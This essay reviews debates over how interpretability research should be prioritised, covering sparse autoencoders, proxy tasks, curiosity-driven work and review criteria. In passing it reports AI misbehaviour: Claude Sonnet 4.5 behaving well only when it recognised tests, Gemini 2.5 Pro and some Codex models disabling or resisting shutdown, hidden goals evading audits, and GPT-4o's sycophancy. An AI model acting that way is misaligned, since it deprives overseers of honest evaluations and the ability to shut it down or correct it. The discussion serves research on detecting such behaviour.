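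The tests therefore support the complaint about slow progress more than the complaint about incentives. Some of the effort on reconstruction brought little practical benefit, and the guided saliency maps may have been a step backwards. This doesn't mean the same people would have achieved more by trying to start new research directions. SAEs were themselves a new direction, and the baselines that beat them were mostly old methods.

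The history of Matryoshka SAEs suggests that better tests might have helped more than bolder ideas. Chanin and colleagues described absorption and proposed a way to measure it in September 2024, and a post on Matryoshka SAEs followed that December. Matryoshka SAEs were an incremental change that addressed this newly measurable defect, and they improved results on the measure for it. This is only one case, so it can't establish a general rule.

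Researchers have also started to test interpretability methods sooner after they are introduced. Guided backpropagation had been in use for almost four years when Adebayo and colleagues published their test. *AxBench* appeared 15 months after Anthropic's first paper on sparse autoencoders. ICML accepted both *SAEBench* and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* in 2025, so its reviewers were at least sometimes willing to reward a benchmark or a negative result.

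## Arguments over which kind of work to prioritise

By the end of 2025, the Google DeepMind team that had worked on sparse autoencoders had also given up the larger goal behind them, which was to reverse engineer neural networks completely. In December, Nanda and colleagues explained why in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and urged other researchers to do the same. Some researchers still want to pursue the larger goal, while others want clearer definitions or more practical results. Most of them think the field favours the wrong kind of work, but they disagree about which kind that is.

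Nanda, Lee Sharkey and David Bau disagree about which kind of work to prioritise, but all three helped write the survey of open problems that Sharkey and colleagues published in January 2025.

### From reverse engineering to proxy tasks

The team's main example comes from another company, Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misbehaviour and found that the rate had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them, so the result revealed little about how it would behave elsewhere. Jack Lindsey's team there used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

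Google DeepMind's team draws two lessons from this. The first is that Lindsey's team repaired a broken safety test while understanding very little of what was happening inside the model. The second is that SAEs did no better than the simple method, although many researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions for this sort of job. Another possible explanation for the 8% is that the direction also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind's team doubts this but thinks it is important to check.

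The team thinks that interpretability researchers, including its own members, are too fond of elaborate methods. It expects the field to do too much curiosity-driven basic science because of researchers' personalities and incentives. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that career pressures push researchers into small, safe improvements. The team admits that it can't easily tell how many people actually work on full reverse engineering.

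Both complaints could describe the team's work in 2024, when its researchers had the motives of basic science but produced incremental results. They had the ambitious goal of finding a readable representation of any activation, yet spent much of their time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The team now says it learned little about the original question in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper on SAEs.

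The team is in a hurry partly because it takes seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, will arrive within two to five years of the post. It wants its research to be useful within about ten years. But it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, so its argument doesn't depend entirely on AGI arriving soon.

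### Rules for focused and exploratory projects

The team wants every project to have a "North Star", a goal that matters for making AGI safe, and a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal. Reconstruction error failed this test because nobody knew what a somewhat better score meant, and a perfect score, which would have been very useful, was unrealistic.

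A focused project starts from the goal and keeps the proxy task in view throughout. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, wanted to control what a model learns from flawed training data. Their proxy task was to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the parts of the activations that represented the unwanted concept.

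An exploratory project starts from curiosity, but with three restrictions:

1. Researchers begin in a setting that is likely to matter for future systems, such as models that reason at length before answering. Tiny models don't qualify unless there is a convincing reason to study them.
2. They explore freely for a fixed period, which at Google DeepMind is about two weeks.
3. They then look for a proxy task that can test what they found. If they can't find one, they extend the period once at most or move on.

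The test also has to measure something that matters outside interpretability. Showing that a direction changes how often a model blackmails someone is better evidence than showing that an SAE feature has a suitable label.

In one exploratory project, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsidered its work. The base model could do this fairly well if someone supplied the "Wait". The researchers guessed that training had mainly taught the model when to reconsider. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should reconsider. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They thought of the test only after finding the pattern.

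In both kinds of project, the team recommends trying the simplest methods first and developing new ones only if those fail. It followed this advice when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. The model always complied when the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, so the team didn't need to examine its activations.

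The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The simple method was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour in this test, but the explanation may not apply to other models.

### Discoveries that nobody could have justified in advance

One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that this way of thinking steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, least of all before they had the theories. A commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, another sceptical post, made the same point about Galileo and the study of electricity, but still thought that too many junior researchers were probably working on interpretability.

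Bau (2025) writes in *In Defense of Curiosity* that when he was asked at a NeurIPS workshop for his opinion of Nanda's post, he replied with the history of Venetian glassmaking. Orgad and colleagues summarise him as defending curiosity-driven research on the grounds that we don't yet know which techniques will lead to useful results.

The team replies that the objection "might be true". Its members agree that some people should do undirected research but disagree about how much of it the field needs. They think the hard part is telling which ideas deserve years of persistence, and that researchers more often stay too long with a bad idea than give up too early on a good one. Both sides can cite Newton, whose curiosity also led him to spend decades on alchemy.

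How well the two-week rule works therefore depends on whether good ideas look promising early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one idea in ten would succeed after 20 weeks of work. Without a deadline, a researcher needs 200 weeks per success on average. Suppose instead that the researcher stops after two weeks unless the idea looks promising, and that 20% of bad ideas look promising by then.

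| Good ideas that look promising after two weeks | Average weeks per success |
|---|---|
| 60% | 105 |
| 29% | about 200 |
| 10% | 542 |

If 60% of good ideas show early promise, the deadline nearly doubles the rate of success, even though it discards the other 40%. If only 10% do, the deadline makes success much rarer. Each side could be right about a different kind of idea. The deadline may suit most projects but still eliminate nearly all of the few that would have opened a new direction.

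A project by Lindsey's team, led by Christina Lu, provides some evidence that two weeks can be too short. The researchers began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" that a chatbot plays is, and spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the role. They could then test, for example, whether strengthening this direction makes a model harder to jailbreak. According to Google DeepMind's account of Lindsey's approach, the project might have made no progress if it had started with proxy tasks.

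Google DeepMind's team replies that Lindsey's group can work under looser rules because it has excellent judgment and is among the first to study new models, where there is more to find. That may be true, but Olah's circuits project would also have missed a two-week deadline by a wide margin. The deadline seems best suited to beginners and to questions where an experiment takes hours.

### What partial understanding can certify

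Lee Sharkey (2023) made the most practical argument for the ambitious goal in *Fundamental vs Applied Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, arguing that many proposed uses of interpretability become much weaker if researchers can't be reasonably confident in their methods. An audit might miss something crucial, especially if a model hides dangerous thoughts where the auditors aren't looking. Regulators would also find it harder to require such audits, because effective regulation usually needs technical clarity.

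An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal, and an audit detects 70% of such goals without false alarms. Any goal the audit finds is real, but finding nothing only lowers the chance that the model has one from 10% to about 3%. If the audit detected only 20% of hidden goals, the chance would fall only to about 8%. Auditors who don't know their method's detection rate can't tell which of these figures applies, and a model that evades known methods would lower that rate without their noticing.

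Partial methods are therefore much better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. Steering helped reveal misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5, but a misbehaviour rate of 0% under steering wouldn't have shown that the model was safe. Orgad and colleagues, who are on the practical side of the debate, agree that researchers still mostly can't make credible claims that a model has no dangerous mechanisms, even when its weights are public.

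Researchers can estimate a detection rate by planting faults. Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and had other researchers, who didn't know what it was, try to find it. Google DeepMind's team considers this an excellent proxy task, but notes that the searchers had access to some obviously suspicious training documents. Some of the successful solutions were essentially sophisticated text searches, which might not work on a goal nobody had planted.

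The team's main objection to the ambitious programme is that its goal still looks far out of reach. Larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones left in their errors, but the remaining error shows no sign of disappearing. When an experimenter disables one component of a network, others may also take over its work, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the component was doing. Even if Sharkey is right that audits need strong confidence, he may have no way to supply it. The team doesn't rule out eventual success, and wants to judge ambitious work by what it achieves on tasks.

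Some supporters of pure research would reject that standard. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes their work as a slow bet that understanding will pay off in ways nobody can specify beforehand. It calls judging tools by a chosen practical measure instead "quietly broken". Google DeepMind's team accepts that a measure can mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would score well on an easy test but miss strategic deception. Barez and colleagues also list the fidelity of proxies as an open problem.

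Automated research might make the ambitious goal more achievable. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* considers a future in which many AGIs do AI research and could, for instance, inspect every item in an SAE in detail. It argues that the effects are too hard to predict and that this is a reason to hedge, but that using those AGIs to supervise other AI systems would probably be a higher priority. This argument supports continuing some ambitious work, but it doesn't show that people should do more of it now.

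### Rewards for work that others can use

Orgad and colleagues object more to how the field evaluates papers than to its goals. They want papers judged partly by their actionability, which they rate on two scales. The first is how precisely the researchers specify an action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions. The second is how well anyone has tested it. Geva and colleagues' 2021 account of key-value memories was low on both scales, while some later methods for editing facts were high.

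Orgad and colleagues blame the shortage of actionable work on venues that reward new methods over practical demonstrations, and on the field's lack of clear signals of success. Interpretability researchers can compare their methods only with other interpretability methods, which they call "grading on a curve". Orgad and colleagues want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning as well.

They offer one figure, from a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. This is weak evidence of a problem, partly because the workshop asked for actionable work, so its submissions probably weren't typical. The figure also depends on the number of reviewers. With three independent reviewers per paper, each would need to mark only about 8% of papers to produce it. It also doesn't measure how ordinary conferences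 treat practical work.

Bau's defence of curiosity applies here too, and some of Orgad and colleagues' own examples support it. Work on induction heads began as an attempt to understand transformers, and Orgad and colleagues credit it with influencing the design of Mamba, a different type of language model. The first paper on induction heads would not have satisfied a reviewer who asked for a tested action.

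They reply that they want the field to track actionability, without immediately requiring it of every paper. This is a reasonable policy for a field, but reviewers judge papers one at a time. A conference that adds actionability to its review form would need to tell reviewers how to judge a paper that lacks it. Otherwise they may treat the new criterion as a requirement, as some seem to have done with novelty.

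Orgad and colleagues also define usefulness more broadly than Google DeepMind's team. They count better model performance as a benefit, whereas some safety researchers regard it as a risk because it makes AI more powerful. Even if everyone agreed to reward useful work, they would still disagree about whether interpretability's influence on Mamba was a success.

### Groundwork before more methods

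Moshkovitz and colleagues want groundwork to come before new methods, though they aren't asking anyone to stop developing methods. To show why an explanation needs a clear purpose, they describe a saliency map of a mammogram. The map may correctly highlight a lesion, but if the radiologist has already found it, the map doesn't help with the diagnosis or the next step. They prefer the precision of counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision. For a rejected loan, that might be a higher income. But they point out that a correct counterfactual could also require the applicant to be younger, so a precise definition doesn't guarantee a useful explanation.

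Moshkovitz and colleagues expect more interpretability methods to add to the confusion, because the field has no clear signal of progress. They are answering the objection that interpretability might advance without much theory, as deep learning did for years. Deep learning had such a signal, they argue, because its methods made measurably better predictions.

The reply is right about deep learning, but it is a stronger argument for better tests than for definitions. Researchers who competed to classify photographs needed labelled photographs and a count of mistakes, not an agreed account of what it means to see. Wu and colleagues' *AxBench* similarly showed, without defining what counts as an explanation, that prompting steered a model better than SAEs did. Adebayo and colleagues' test of saliency maps also needed only a claim that could be shown to be false.

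Their argument is stronger when the product is an explanation for a person. Researchers have several tests of whether a saliency map is faithful to the model. These tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. A ranking of methods means little until someone decides which kind of faithfulness matters. In that area, more methods probably would add to the confusion.

They also consider the opposite objection, that the field is too young for foundations and might formalise methods that don't work. They answer this fairly well by saying that they want frameworks for judging future methods, not theorems about present ones. They are less convincing when they say that careful groundwork may bring larger and more lasting advances than a series of small changes to methods. They give no comparison to support this, and Matryoshka SAEs, a small change made soon after researchers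 found a way to measure absorption, suggest that groundwork and small changes work best together.

Their most useful proposal is a compromise between cheap automatic scores and expensive user studies. Researchers would first check whether a score predicts how well people perform a particular task with the explanations. If maps with a higher stability score helped radiologists make fewer mistakes, researchers could use that score for that task; otherwise, they would have to find another. This would give the field something like deep learning's signal of progress for each task that has such a score.

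### Stokes's two questions

*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a 2026 paper listed at ICML, argues that researchers do not have to choose between pragmatic and ambitious work. It borrows its central idea from Donald Stokes, an American political scientist who rejected the usual picture of a single line from basic to applied research. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Stokes asked separately whether a project seeks fundamental understanding and whether it seeks a practical use.

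Niels Bohr studied the atom only to understand it, while Thomas Edison worked on electric lighting only for its practical use. Louis Pasteur sought both understanding and use when he studied why wine and milk spoil and helped establish the germ theory of disease. Stokes called this combination use-inspired basic research. Three interpretability projects fit the scheme roughly as follows.

| Project | Seeks understanding? | Seeks use? | Closest to |
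|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues' study of curve detectors | Yes | Not directly | Bohr |
| Meng, Bau and colleagues' work on locating and editing facts | Yes | Yes | Pasteur |
| Lindsey's steering of Sonnet 4.5 | Only a little | Yes | Edison |

The paper argues that use-inspired research could produce solutions that work in new situations, along with knowledge of where they should fail. Steering Sonnet 4.5 shows why this would be valuable. Lindsey's team had a steering direction that worked on one model, but Anthropic will need to test later models too. To make the project more like Pasteur's work, researchers would study how models represent the fact that they are being tested, and use what they learn to predict when the method will stop working.

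The scheme helps correct the assumption that useful work must be shallow. It is less helpful for deciding what to fund, because nearly everyone in this debate could claim to do Pasteur's kind of work. Many circuits researchers hoped that their work would eventually make AI safer, so the answer to the second question depends on how distant a use may be. In its exploratory projects, Google DeepMind also seeks understanding in settings that matter in practice. The scheme doesn't help decide whether such a project should get two weeks or two years, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

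### Potts's answer to the sceptics

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher and co-author of *AxBench*, is less inclined to redirect the field. He had seen neural networks, text generation and reinforcement learning go from unfashionable to central, and worried about steering people away from topics that might turn out to matter. He therefore answered the sceptics' claims one at a time in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), which he wrote for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic had organised.

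He answers people who think neural networks are too complex to understand by saying that biologists study systems nobody designed and aren't discouraged. He responds to the criticism that interpretability hasn't improved any models with several examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way to visualise what a network responds to and built a better image classifier. Research on induction heads led to better alternatives to the transformer. Researchers who studied how transformers represent word positions found the limits of the early scheme and replaced it with others that helped models handle much longer texts.

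Potts also uses the last case to answer Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the claim that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat systems built on human knowledge. Potts argues that interpretability can show where a simple design fails, so that someone can replace it with another simple design that scales better, without having to add human knowledge to the model.

However, Potts counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability. By that standard, almost any careful improvement to a neural network counts as a success for the field. A funder deciding whether to pay for circuit analysis needs evidence of what circuit analysis itself has contributed, which the history of word positions doesn't provide.

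Potts is more cautious about safety, where he wrote that he still had no success story to point to. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis and fixed it by changing the model's later training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had used a circuit or looked at particular activations.

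Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, which came after his essay, is closer to the success he was hoping for because it affected a safety test of a model about to be released. It still falls slightly short, since he wanted cutting-edge interpretability to play a meaningful part and the method was very simple.

Potts's advice draws on almost every side of the argument. He wants deeper theory, analysis of phenomena people care about, more concrete improvements to models and less dependence on AI safety as a purpose. Otherwise he wants the field to continue in its "creative, chaotic way". This fits Kitcher's case for dividing researchers among several methods, but Potts doesn't say how many should work on each. He also reminds discouraged researchers that number theory looked irrelevant before modern encryption. The example is better as encouragement than as evidence, because there is no list of obscure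 subjects that stayed irrelevant to compare it with.

### Checklists, review criteria and proxy tasks

Of the proposed remedies, checklists and proxy tasks affect how researchers plan their work, while changes to peer review affect what they gain from doing it.

| Remedy | What it asks for | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues' checklist | A clear goal and audience, a proposed action, and a realistic test against standard baselines | No test of the checklist |
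| Moshkovitz and colleagues' checklist | Definitions, claims that could fail, tests of faithfulness, a real use and tests with people | No test of the checklist, though earlier papers have met each item separately |
| Broader review criteria | Credit for practical results, or for defining problems and designing tests | Indirect evidence from other fields and venues |
| Google DeepMind's proxy tasks | An early or final test on a task linked to a larger goal | The team's own experience and selected projects |

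Both checklists include stating a purpose and testing the work in realistic conditions, but a paper could satisfy one and fail the other. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 had a clear goal, a concrete action and a visible effect, but no formal definition of what the steering direction represented. A careful study of whether counterfactuals help loan applicants might meet Moshkovitz and colleagues' criteria without beating a baseline such as prompting, because it has no obvious baseline.

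Neither checklist would change much if researchers got no credit for the extra work, because a user study takes time that a student could spend on another paper. Moshkovitz and colleagues recognise this and ask reviewers to treat problem definitions and evaluation design as contributions in their own right. Orgad and colleagues similarly want the community to reward practical results. There is some reason to think that venues can do this, since journals that call themselves interdisciplinary rate interdisciplinary papers more favourably, and ICML has accepted benchmarks and negative results on SAEs. But this shows only that venues can accept different kinds of work, and nobody seems to have measured whether a field advances faster afterwards.

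The evidence is best for proxy tasks, though it isn't strong. Google DeepMind's team says that if it had not tried SAEs on practical tasks, it would have struggled to decide with any confidence that they deserved less effort. Independent tests of probing and steering also supported that decision, so it looks sound. It is harder to tell whether the whole approach produces better research, because the team chose its own examples and models changed at the same time. Newer models showed behaviour that was more interesting to study, so a team that had kept its old methods might also have found more in 2025 than in 2024.

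MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced supervisors, could test part of this. It hosted both the project on flawed training data and the one on reasoning models. It could randomly assign half of its projects to choose a proxy task in the first week and the other half to explore first, then have outside researchers judge the results a year later without knowing which rule each project had followed. This would show which rule works better for a typical beginner's project, but it wouldn't settle the argument about breakthroughs. If one project in 50 opened a new direction, a trial with 100 projects would produce about two, far too few to show which rule had helped.
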